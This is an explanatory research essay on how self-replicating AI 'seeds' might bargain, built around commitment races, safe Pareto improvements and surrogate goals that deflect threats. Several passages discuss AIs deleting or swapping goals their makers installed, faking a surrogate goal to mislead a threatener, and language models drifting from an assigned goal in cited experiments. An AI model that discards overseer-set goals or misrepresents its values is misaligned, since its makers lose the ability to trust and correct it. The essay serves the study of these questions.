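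Besides a number to demand, the launcher of an open-minded seed would have to give it principles for assigning probabilities to possibilities the launcher never thought of, and permission to change its demands when it thinks of one. The seed could still reject every message from home, because the changes would come from its own reasoning. But a hostile counterpart might try to plant ideas that serve its own interests, such as the idea that the counterpart is too crazy to back down. Macé and colleagues note that others may find an open-minded policy harder to simulate, which would make it less effective as a commitment. A launcher that wants others to believe its seed will stick to its demands may therefore prefer a closed-minded seed.

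Open-mindedness mainly helps when the launcher has overlooked something. If B's launcher had never heard of A's idea of fairness, an open-minded B could take it into account and perhaps avoid a war. But if both launchers knew about both ideas and each chose the one that favored its own seed, open-mindedness would give neither seed anything new to consider.

### A solution proposed in 2025

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that superintelligent AIs (ASIs) don't need to rush to commit, because an agent can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it doesn't look at the other side's first. It should then ask for roughly half and attach a penalty that grows with the size of any clash.

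In the post's example, two agents divide a pie without seeing each other's demands. There is no conflict if each asks for 49%, but if each asks for 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each agent's final share *x* is then 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), which gives 47%. The additional penalty deters greedy demands, since without it an agent could demand 70% and still be sure of keeping 49%.

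By the same formula, if both sides ask for 50 + *e* percent, each gets 50 − 3*e* percent. Two demands for 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands for about 67% leave both with nothing. Small clashes cause only small losses, but the method depends on both sides guessing well.

The post's author soon became less sure. On 13 April the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but worried that an agent might imagine its rival accurately enough to come under its influence before committing. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its policy, giving in to any rival that had made itself unable to back down before it could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because it avoids fights without encouraging anyone new to make the same commitment. But if agents add the exception, rivals that blindly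 committed themselves win, and the race may start again. The author now claims only that the method could keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

This flaw could be serious for seeds. A rival that launched its seed before any news from our launcher could have reached it seems to qualify for the exception, and many distant rivals would be in that position. A reader of the post offered a partial answer, arguing that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to create an immovable agent. For seeds, the launcher makes that decision. The prospect of refusals could still deter a launcher from building an immovable seed, but only if the launcher considers it before launch.

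### What current models can do

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help (DiGiovanni, 2026, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). It doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or the people overseeing them might first rule out these improvements by mistake. The Center thinks even a modest increase in the odds that AIs use them is worth working for, because wars between powerful AIs could do so much harm.

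There is little evidence from existing models. The agenda, published in April 2026, reports that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some conceptual tasks. This is the researchers' informal impression of the models they had then, and newer models may do better. The Center has since started testing how willing models are to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and is building a benchmark of how well they understand the subject. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and isn't sure how much we can learn about later models from today's.

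Better reasoning might not fix every bad attitude to bargaining. The agenda cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the claim that an AI's attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An AI that judges decision theories by its own current standards may keep preferring the one it started with, however capable it becomes. So if a launcher relies on its seed to work out a better way of bargaining during the journey, the seed may instead keep the attitudes it had at launch.

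## What is a surrogate goal, and how does it make a threat harmless?

Even very capable seeds may sometimes meet when one is committed to refusing a threat and the other to carrying it out. A launcher that can't rule out such meetings can still influence what the threat targets. Before launch, it can pick an event that means nothing to it, such as the making of a particular metal object, and build its seed to want to prevent that event as much as it wants to prevent real disasters. Another seed can then pressure the launcher's seed by threatening to cause that event. If the launcher's seed refuses and the other follows through, the launcher loses nothing it cares about.

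### The platinum sphere

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* named the idea a year later and gave its best-known example. Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. To protect herself, Alice adds a strong desire to prevent the existence of any platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If all goes well, Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay, Bob has to find almost 900 kilograms of platinum to carry out the threat, and Alice is horrified but survives.

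Baumann suggests that the anger some people feel when others burn a flag or a holy book may be a human example of a surrogate goal, with the flag standing in for the country's success, but admits that this is debatable. People can't easily change what they care about on purpose, whereas an AI's designers could build in a surrogate goal from the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. The designers make an AI regard someone writing a certain meaningless number on paper as the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to write that number. The added goal would also help if a cosmic ray flipped a bit and reversed the AI's goals, because the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper instead of whatever its makers most feared. Yudkowsky thought the trick would fail because the AI would have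 a reason to delete the added goal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. A business owner lets an AI agent make some decisions, and a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market. The owner could instruct the agent to care just as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the negative advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead. It has the same chance of getting its way and loses the same $100 if the threat fails, but nobody sees any negative advertising.

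### What the threatener can still get

A surrogate goal removes only the harm that Bob would do to Alice's original goals by carrying out a threat. Bob can still extort her. Alice may well hand over her money to prevent the sphere, and Baumann thinks that ideally she would respond to Bob's threats just as she did before. If she ignored threats to make spheres, Bob would go back to threatening her life. A malicious agent could therefore still become more powerful through extortion.

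For some launchers, most of the danger could be that someone will cause enormous suffering to punish their seed. Such a launcher would probably accept losing a few star systems to extortionists if that removed the risk. It could also combine the surrogate goal with other defences against extortion.

The more obvious defences have drawbacks. A seed that never gives in makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to resist the policy. A launcher could instead have its seed pay counterparts a fixed amount to leave it alone, but it would have to know how much to offer, which depends on what each counterpart would otherwise do. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal avoids both problems. The threatener loses nothing, and nobody has to estimate in advance how strong its bargaining position is or whether it will make a threat. This helps a launcher that knows almost nothing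 about whom its seed will meet.

### Staying out of the way

An agent with an extra goal will usually do worse by its original goals, because it spends some of its effort on the new one. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to make no difference unless somebody is making a threat. One way is to choose a goal about something that almost never happens by itself. Platinum spheres of exactly 42.82 cm don't occur in nature, so Alice can go about her life as before. She could make the goal even safer by specifying a temperature or a complicated, irregular shape. A seed that hated platinum in general would be much less useful, because it might refuse to mine asteroids that contain any.

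Baumann considers it more elegant to make the goal *dormant*, so that it becomes active only when someone makes a threat. Alice would then mind only the spheres that Bob made to carry out a threat. But this works only if the agent can recognize a threat, and Baumann says it is quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threatened action as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. Imagine that a counterpart offers to stop making platinum spheres if the seed gives it some refined metal. If the counterpart needs the spheres for its own machinery, the offer is a trade, and the seed's surrogate goal of preventing spheres should stay dormant. If it makes them only because the seed hates them, the offer is a threat. The seed receives the same message in both cases, so it has to work out why an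 unfamiliar machine is making the spheres. If it mistakes a trade for a threat, it may give up metal to prevent something harmless. If it makes the opposite mistake, it won't mind the spheres, and the counterpart may threaten something the launcher does care about.

A surrogate goal could even be to prevent something the launcher would love to see, such as a thriving city. A counterpart would then threaten to build the city, and carrying out the threat would do good. The goal would have to be dormant, because otherwise the seed would always be working against its launcher's hopes. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

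### Keeping the two goals apart

A threatener shouldn't be able to attack the surrogate goal and the original goal with a single act. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate goal for Alice, because Bob could attack both goals by threatening to kill her. A launcher that wants to prevent suffering would make the same mistake if its surrogate goal were to prevent some rare kind of suffering.

Bob might also make two separate threats, one against Alice's life and one involving the sphere. Even if Alice minded the sphere more than her own death, the two threats together would be more frightening than either alone. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If a larger sphere is worse than a smaller one, a threatener who wants a bigger threat can threaten a larger sphere instead.

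It would also matter how the scale measures size, because a sphere twice as wide needs eight times as much platinum. If the seed minded the wider sphere only twice as much, a threatener who wanted to double the pressure would have to pay eight times the price, and might find it cheaper to add a default threat. A scale based on weight would avoid this, at least if the price per kilogram stayed the same.

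### Convincing the threatener

What Bob threatens depends on whether he believes Alice has a surrogate goal. If she has added one but he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because Alice still cares about her life and responds to such threats as she always did. A commenter on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* also argues for keeping the original goal alongside the surrogate, because an agent that had replaced its original goal might respond badly if somebody threatened that goal by mistake.

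Alice might be tempted to fake a surrogate goal. If Bob wrongly believed that she hated platinum spheres, he would threaten to make one, and she could easily refuse his demand because she wouldn't mind the sphere. But Bob may realize that she is pretending and go back to threatening her life.

Once Alice hates the spheres, she has a strong reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use it against her. She should therefore tell people about the change before she makes it. A launcher is well placed to do this, since it can publish the surrogate goal while it is still building the seed and doesn't yet share the seed's reasons for secrecy.

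Baumann hopes the problem will disappear for advanced AIs, because a threatener might be able to simulate its target accurately and see what it cares about. Rivals in the same solar system could perhaps inspect each other's seeds before departure. But a machine that first meets a seed around a distant star may have no evidence of what the seed cares about except the seed's own claims.

### Neither punishing threateners nor rewarding them

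The last of Baumann's main conditions is *threatener-neutrality*, which means that threats should be about as attractive to make as they were before.

If a surrogate goal makes threats less profitable, would-be threateners may try to discourage its use by punishing the target in ways that harm its original goal. Before Alice adopts the surrogate goal, she doesn't care about spheres, so Bob can deter her from adopting it only by threatening something she already values, such as her life. Similarly, a rival that wanted to stop a launcher from building a threat-resistant seed would have to threaten the launcher itself.

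*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives some reasons to expect this resistance. Other parties may already be committed to resisting any "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves them worse off. Many people seem to be, because they have a sense of fairness and an instinct to retaliate. Others may want a reputation for resisting coercion. A reputation for accepting changes that leave everyone at least as well off should usually help, so a neutral surrogate goal ought to meet less opposition.

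Baumann allows that a firm commitment never to give in might still be useful, despite the risk of punishment. An agent that wants to make such a commitment could add its surrogate goal first. Anyone who then wanted to punish the agent for the commitment could do so by making spheres.

A surrogate goal that makes threats more profitable may also encourage more of them. Making platinum spheres is legal, unlike making death threats, so Bob might start making threats he wouldn't have risked before. He would then take more of Alice's money, and victims of extortion usually lose more than extortionists gain.

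To stay neutral, the surrogate goal should become easier or harder to attack whenever the original goal does. Platinum spheres are a questionable choice, because better mining could make them cheap without making murder any easier. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each set of circumstances. The difficulty of carrying out each threat could change a great deal during a seed's journey. Baumann also points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will rarely know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

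### When several agents share a fear

Alice's relatives don't want her to die either. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can frighten only one of them by threatening any one surrogate goal, but he can frighten the whole family by threatening to kill Alice, so he may prefer the original threat. Baumann concludes that agents with the same original goal may need the same surrogate goal.

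If a launcher sends out thousands of seeds that all want to avoid the same disaster but have different surrogate goals, a counterpart that wants to pressure the whole fleet will threaten the disaster. The launcher can prevent this by giving every seed the same surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when the goals of different launchers partly overlap. If all launchers use platinum spheres, one launcher's seeds may give up resources because of threats meant for another's. Baumann proposes matching surrogate goals to original goals so that agents have similar surrogates if and only if their original goals are similar. But everyone would have to use the same matching, and there is no obvious one to pick. Some agents might also want to cheat by choosing an unusual surrogate that attracts fewer threats. Launchers that have never been in contact could hardly coordinate on a matching.

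### Giving in equally often

Alice's feelings about platinum matter to Bob only because they affect how often she pays. An agent could therefore get the benefits of a surrogate goal just by responding to threats in the right way. Baumann notes that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, because it would take sphere threats seriously if that were the best policy.

DiGiovanni has since turned this into a definition. A *surrogate threat* is a threat to cause an outcome that would leave the threatener worse off but would not harm the target's original goal. The target's policy has *concession equivalence* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

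More generally, let *c* be the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat. A policy is α-concession-equivalent if the target gives in to that threat as often as it would to an equally credible default threat for which this loss is α*c*. Ordinary concession equivalence is the case where α is just above 1.

The definition uses the threatener's losses because they determine which threat it makes. If both threats are equally likely to work, a threatener that wants only the concession will choose the one with the smaller loss to itself if it fails. It doesn't matter to the threatener that one would cause a catastrophe for the target's launcher and the other would produce a lump of metal.

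If α is exactly 1, the threatener has no preference between the two threats and might make the default threat anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues test this version with language models, partly because they think it is harder to implement. They also mention another way to break the tie, in which the designers make the agent somewhat less likely to give in to default threats. But a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, will then make a default threat to an agent that refuses more often.

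### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how concession equivalence protects the launcher. A counterpart demands something worth 20 to each side, and the seed gives in 70% of the time. If the seed refuses, the counterpart always carries out its threat. The counterpart would lose 10 by carrying out the default threat, which would do 1,000 worth of harm to what the launcher cares about. It would lose 9 by carrying out the surrogate threat, which would do no harm, so α is 10/9, or about 1.11.

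| | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's expected gain from concessions | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| Counterpart's expected cost of carrying out the threat | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 |
| **Counterpart's expected payoff** | **11** | **11.3** |
| Launcher's expected loss from concessions | 14 | 14 |
| **Launcher's expected harm from executed threats** | **0.3 × 1,000 = 300** | **0** |

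The counterpart prefers the surrogate threat because it expects 11.3 instead of 11. The launcher's total expected loss falls from 314 to 14, and the remaining 14 comes entirely from concessions.

Each time the seed refuses, the switch saves the counterpart 1 and the launcher 1,000. If the seed always gives in, the switch changes nothing. Neither side needs to know how often the seed will give in to see that the switch won't leave it worse off, which is why a surrogate goal can count as a safe Pareto improvement.

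The surrogate threat makes extortion slightly more tempting because the threatener loses less by carrying it out. A default threat is worth making if the seed gives in more than a third of the time, and a surrogate threat if it gives in more than 9/29 of the time, or about 31%. If the difference in losses were smaller, the two figures would be closer. DiGiovanni likewise expects the counterpart to raise its demands very slightly at most.

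However, the seed has to keep giving in to surrogate threats. Refusing them no longer hurts the launcher, so the launcher may be tempted to build a tougher seed. But if the seed gives in to surrogate threats less than about 69% of the time, while still giving in to default threats 70% of the time, the counterpart does better with the default threat, and the launcher is no better off than it was without the surrogate goal.

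Doubts about the surrogate goal have a similar effect. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 2% chance that the goal is fake, in which case the seed would ignore the surrogate threat. The counterpart then expects the threat to succeed 68.6% of the time, which is already too low. DiGiovanni suggests a larger α for such cases, to compensate threateners for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work. If the doubt were 5%, carrying out the surrogate threat would have to lower the counterpart's payoff by no more than about 6.8. But that weakens neutrality, because a counterpart without doubts would now expect almost 12 from making a threat, up from 11.

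A discount can overcome only so much doubt. If the counterpart thinks the chance of a fake is above 3/14, or about 21%, it will prefer the default threat even if carrying out the surrogate threat would take no resources. A counterpart that can't inspect the seed could easily be that suspicious.

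## Would a surrogate goal keep working long after launch?

In the worked example, the counterpart lost 10 by carrying out the default threat and 9 by carrying out the surrogate threat. That difference of 1 is the counterpart's only reason to choose the harmless threat. The difference could disappear if the counterpart has losses that nobody else knows about, if metal is scarce around another star, or if the seed wants to change its own goals. A launcher that has lost contact with its seed couldn't restore it.

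### A counterpart with hidden costs

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models hidden costs with a short game. The target either hands over something worth *R* or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener can do nothing or carry out its threat, which costs the target *T* and the threatener *C*. If the target knows that *C* is above zero, it can safely refuse, because the threatener would be worse off carrying out the threat than doing nothing.

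The game changes if only the threatener knows its payoff from carrying out the threat, which Baumann calls θ (theta). This payoff may be positive, for instance if a reputation for following through is worth more to the threatener than what it loses by attacking. The threatener goes ahead if θ is at least zero, and the target gives in if *R* is less than *T* multiplied by the chance that the threatener will go ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 100 and *R* is 20. A target that puts the chance at 10% will refuse, since it expects to lose 10 by refusing and 20 by giving in, but one time in ten the threatener goes ahead and the target loses 100.

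Once the target has a surrogate goal, the threatener has two hidden payoffs: θ*O* from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ*S* from carrying out one against the surrogate. It threatens the surrogate goal only if θ*S* is higher. If *p* is the chance that it carries out its threat, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

*p* × *T* × (probability that θ*S* > θ*O*)

The launcher can easily misjudge which threat gives the counterpart the higher payoff. Suppose the counterpart in the worked example has weapons left over from an earlier war, so the default threat would lower its payoff by 7 instead of 10. The launcher still expects it to prefer the surrogate threat, which would lower its payoff by 9, but the counterpart makes the default threat.

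A launcher can allow for such surprises by greatly reducing what the counterpart would lose by carrying out the surrogate threat. But a threatener with less to lose can bargain harder. Baumann estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution, under which the target concedes *k*(*T* − *C*)/2. Here *T* and *C* are the target's and the threatener's losses if the threat is carried out, and *k* measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1. If the threat is fully credible and *C* falls by 2 units, the target concedes 1 unit more.

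In Baumann's example, both hidden payoffs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat is better for the threatener by µ on average. The table applies the formulas to invented values: a 10% chance of suffering a harm of 100, with *k* set to 1.

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (µ) | Share of threats it attracts | Expected harm avoided (out of 10) | Expected extra concessions | Net benefit to the launcher |
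|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 7.6 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.2 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 98% | 9.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

A tiny advantage would attract every threat to the surrogate goal if both sides knew all the costs, but it attracts only about half of them when costs are hidden. Baumann concludes that a launcher can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still expect the surrogate goal to attract most threats, but that the loss may be well worth accepting if the harm is large. In the table, where the harm is 100, the best advantage is about 2.6. If the harm were 10, the best advantage would be only about 0.2, and 44% of threats would still target the original goal.

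The launcher also has to guess how much hidden costs vary among counterparts it has never met. If those costs vary five times as much as it assumed, an advantage of 2 attracts 61% of threats instead of 92%.

### When neither side is sure

Surrogate goals can also fail when nobody has any secrets. In Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, the threatener has to estimate how vulnerable each goal is to threats, and both sides know how uncertain the estimates are. Vulnerability covers how much the target cares about the goal, what it costs to attack and how third parties would react. If *Xi* and *Xs* are the estimated vulnerabilities of the initial and surrogate goals, and *U*(*x*) is what the threatener gains by threatening a goal of vulnerability *x*, it chooses the surrogate goal only if

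E[*U*(*Xs*)] > E[*U*(*Xi*)]

where E means the average over everything the threatener thinks possible.

A surrogate goal may fail to draw threats away from the original goal even if its average vulnerability is higher. Suppose the counterpart knows the original goal's vulnerability is 1 and thinks the surrogate's is either 0.5 or 2, with equal odds, for an average of 1.25. Suppose it also strongly wants to avoid threatening a target that barely cares, and gains little extra from threatening one that cares a great deal. Baumann represents such a threatener with the utility function *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the target's vulnerability. Its expected utility is 0 from threatening the original goal and ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.5 = −0.25 from threatening the surrogate, so it makes the default threat.

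Baumann derives the general condition for vulnerability estimates that are lognormally distributed because they are the product of many independent factors. If µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the vulnerability, a threatener with *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x* chooses the surrogate goal only if µ*s* − σ*s*²/2 > µ*i* − σ*i*²/2. For *U*(*x*) = *xᵃ* the condition is µ*s* + *a*σ*s*²/2 > µ*i* + *a*σ*i*²/2. The next table uses these conditions to show how vulnerable the surrogate goal has to seem on average if the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability is exactly 1.

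| What the counterpart gains, *U*(*x*) | Moderate uncertainty (σ*s* = 1) | High uncertainty (σ*s* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | above 1 | above 1 |
| √*x* | above 1.28 | above 2.72 |
| 1 − 1/*x* | above 2.72 | above 54.6 |

A surrogate goal that has to look more than fifty times as vulnerable as the original would badly weaken the seed's bargaining position, and the launcher might not be able to create that impression. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have utility functions like the one in the last row. However, the target can probably do more to raise the average estimate than to reduce the uncertainty.

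Seeds seem likely to face a lot of this uncertainty. A counterpart can guess that almost any seed would mind losing its factories, but has no such reason to think a seed would mind a metal sphere. Watching the seed may even increase the doubt. Baumann points out that we learn what agents value mostly from what they do, and a good surrogate goal is supposed to leave an agent's behavior unchanged until somebody makes a threat. After ten thousand years, a seed may have a long record of defending its factories and none of caring about spheres. It could use some resources to prevent spheres and so show that it cares, but that would waste part of what the surrogate goal was meant to protect.

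### Different stars, different prices

The cost of each threat also depends on where the seed is and what technology its counterpart has. Suppose platinum is so scarce in one system that the surrogate threat costs the counterpart 14 instead of 9, while the default threat still costs 10. The counterpart then goes back to the default threat, which exposes the launcher to disaster. In another system, better mining has cut the cost of the surrogate threat to 1. This invites more extortion, because the counterpart now expects 13.7 from making a threat instead of 11, and a threat is worth making even if the seed gives in only 5% of the time. When the surrogate threat cost 9, the seed had to give in about a third of the time.

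A launcher could try to avoid both problems with a *surrogate goal function*, the kind of rule Baumann suggests for matching the surrogate goal to the circumstances. The launcher could write the rule before departure and let the seed apply it to whatever it finds. One fairly simple rule would build on the money-burning example from Oesterheld and colleagues. The seed would mind if a counterpart destroyed its own energy or metal, and would respond to the counterpart destroying nine units as it would to an attack that used up ten of the counterpart's units. The ratio between the two amounts would then stay the same around every star.

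The seed would still have to estimate how much the counterpart would lose from an attack, which brings back the problem of hidden losses. The counterpart also has to be able to apply the rule. Baumann considers an even more flexible version, in which Alice declares that she cares about whichever surrogate goal she would choose if she could get all the details right. A threatener that can't work out which goal that is can't threaten it, and may threaten her original goal instead. This gives a launcher a reason to keep its rule simple enough for a stranger to apply.

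### Many seeds and many launchers

A rule that picks a different surrogate goal in each system conflicts with the earlier advice to give a whole fleet the same one. If ten seeds around neighbouring stars all want to avoid the same disaster but have ten different surrogate goals, a counterpart can threaten them all with one default threat that costs it 10, while ten separate surrogate threats would cost it 90.

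The conflict is milder if each seed cares only about its own system, because no single act then threatens seeds around different stars, and seeds around the same star would get the same surrogate goal from the rule. It is worse if the launcher wants to prevent suffering everywhere, since all its seeds would object to a single act of cruelty. Such a launcher could make its seeds care about each other's surrogate goals. A threat against one surrogate goal would then threaten every seed, provided the distant seeds hear of it and the counterpart believes that they care.

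If launchers' goals only partly overlap, Baumann's proposed mapping from original goals to surrogate goals would have to be *isometric*, meaning that it preserves the distances between goals, so launchers with similar goals would need similar surrogate goals. Strangers can easily make their surrogate goals different by basing them on long random numbers, but that doesn't help them choose similar ones. Even if they could talk, they might prefer different mappings because they expect different things from their neighbours. An unusual surrogate goal might attract fewer threats, but Baumann notes that a popular one could be safer if the agents who share it are strong enough to forbid threats against it.

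### Would the seed delete its surrogate goal?

Even a well-calibrated surrogate goal is useless if the seed gets rid of it. Yudkowsky's objection in the Arbital article is about an AI whose goals are *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* is what its makers value and *W* is an added aversion to a meaningless event. The AI may notice that this event would happen only because *W* disvalues it. It then has a reason to leave *W* out of its successor. A seed builds a successor every time it copies itself, so it would have many opportunities to drop *W*.

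Theorists usually expect an AI to protect its goals, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of this for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals. But the proof assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to such changes, and a counterpart that chooses its threats based on the seed's values does react.

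Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, list three conditions that would account for most cases in which an AI wants to change its goals: it expects the change to serve its current goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe what it values. A surrogate goal works only if counterparts know about it, so a seed that worries about threats and has a working surrogate goal already meets the last two conditions. It would meet the first if it expected to gain by the change.

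An invented example suggests that a seed would gain little by deleting its surrogate goal and a lot by replacing it. Suppose the seed counts the creation of a platinum sphere as a loss of 1,000, the same as the disaster its launcher fears. It refuses 30% of threats, and its counterpart carries out all of those.

| What the seed does | What happens next | Expected loss per threat, by the seed's present goals |
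|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | The counterpart threatens to make spheres | 300 |
| Deletes it openly | The counterpart threatens the disaster | 300 |
| Deletes it secretly | The seed refuses every sphere threat, so the counterpart makes a sphere each time | 1,000 |
| Replaces it openly with a fear of glass cubes | The counterpart threatens to make cubes | 0 |

Yudkowsky's AI has more reason to delete *W* because it considers the meaningless event worse than anything its makers fear. If the seed counted a sphere as a loss of 5,000 and still refused 30% of threats, it would expect to lose 1,500 by keeping the goal and 300 by deleting it. A launcher can weaken this motive by designing the seed to consider the surrogate threat only about as bad as the default threat.

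Baumann also expects the modified agent to be tempted to use the same trick again, for example by replacing its fear of spheres with a fear of glass cubes. This could hurt the launcher, even though the launcher cares no more about cubes than about spheres, and a seed that still held its original goal would avoid picking a surrogate that harmed that goal. A counterpart that sees a seed replace one fear with another has little reason to build cubes, because the seed may fear something else by the time they are ready. The counterpart is likely to threaten the original goal instead, because it is the only one the seed never gives up.

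As a possible repair, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would otherwise happen at least once on its own. The seed would then have a reason to keep the goal, because a successor without it wouldn't prevent the natural cases. The makers would have to give the goal a low enough weight that the AI spends only a little effort on prevention. The repair would also make the goal more credible, since counterparts could watch the seed prevent the event. But it gives up some of the non-interference Baumann wanted, and it doesn't stop a seed from adding a stronger aversion to glass cubes.

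Baumann has two answers to Yudkowsky. One is to make the agent commit to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake. Baumann says it isn't clear how to implement this, and that making changes impossible could also block useful changes nobody has thought of yet. This is a serious drawback for a seed, which may have to correct its launcher's mistakes without help. For example, if the launcher misjudged the price of platinum, a seed that can never alter its surrogate goal can't correct the error.

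Exceptions to the ban are hard to write. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then kills all the humans, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal, so DiGiovanni suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't ask humans. A distant seed can almost never ask, so the exception would nearly always apply, and it would allow the swap from spheres to cubes. Everitt and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only beneficial self-modifications.

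A launcher could instead store a copy of the AI from before it acquired the surrogate goal, and let that copy approve or reject changes. The copy wouldn't fear spheres, so it would have no reason to escape that fear. But like the launcher, it would be tempted to refuse every sphere threat, so it would make good decisions only if it understood how counterparts would respond.

Baumann also proposes an updateless agent, which takes sphere threats seriously without coming to hate spheres, so it has no fear of them to delete. Its policy can set different responses for different local prices.

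This works only if the seed stays updateless. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent last when it can modify itself, a question known as *tiling*, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results offer some support, but they are far from guaranteeing that a real machine would stay updateless. An updateless seed also relies on its launcher's original probabilities, so it needs the open-mindedness described earlier to correct for possibilities the launcher never imagined.

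### Billions of copies

To keep its surrogate goal, a seed must also pass it on intact. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that digital storage can preserve even complicated goals for billions of years. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and regularly reset all the copies to the majority value. If errors occur independently in each copy, each additional copy makes a wrong majority much less likely.

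For example, using invented numbers, suppose 100 billion seeds each carry a million bits of bargaining rules and check them daily for a billion years, and each stored copy of a bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks. With three copies of every bit, the fleet would have about 100 billion errors. With five copies it would have about 400, and with seven the chance of even one error would be about one in a million. A meteor strike would destroy copies stored side by side, so a well-designed seed would also keep some far apart.

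Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, also favors error-correcting codes for interstellar probes. Another safeguard, cutting off centrally supplied materials, wouldn't work far from home. Counters that limit the number of generations can fail, much as cancer cells escape the limits on cell division. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) is more pessimistic and argues that even optimally designed probes end in an "error catastrophe" because their components have finite accuracy. If so, seeds may not get very far. But the paper predicts that the probes will break down, rather than keep working well after losing their surrogate goal.

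A perfectly copied seed can still change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be mixed up with our habits and ways of thinking, and if an AI's goals are like that, new experiences might occasionally shift them. The concepts that define a goal can also change meaning. "A platinum sphere 42.82 cm across" is fairly unlikely to do so, but a dormant surrogate goal also depends on the concept of a threat, which is much vaguer.

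Even a small drift in the seed's behavior could stop a surrogate goal from working. In the worked example, the counterpart goes back to the default threat if the seed's rate of giving in to surrogate threats falls by little more than one percentage point. Such a change could go unnoticed for a very long time, because a seed that nobody threatens never uses its surrogate goal. Finnveden and colleagues observe that errors are easier to repair when they cause an immediate malfunction than when they only rarely matter.

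Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to catch such changes. A seed could start a fresh copy of its original mind for important decisions, test other copies in simulated crises, or let many copies with slightly different experiences vote. For a surrogate goal, the obvious test is to threaten some copies with spheres and others with the disaster, and compare how often they give in. Voting works against random drift but not against an argument that persuades every copy, and the case for replacing spheres with cubes might be such an argument. They also mention that an institution could keep its AIs away from troublesome arguments, but a seed protected like this could hardly be open-minded.

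They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. They assume that AI can do everything humans can and that people have learned to give it the goals they intend.

Experiments on today's AIs hint at how drift might pass from one seed to the next. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. All the models tested except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to the goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the experiments. In some runs, models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

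Much stronger models now exist, and a seed's AI might work quite differently. Still, a new seed that starts by reading its parent's records could pick up its parent's drift, even if the stored goals are perfect. The launcher could have each new seed start from the original files alone, but the seed wouldn't know what its parent had learned about the neighbours.

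## Can surrogate goals be given to AI systems today?

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on giving surrogate goals to AI systems. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat of real harm. Simply instructing the models to do so worked badly, but two other approaches came close.

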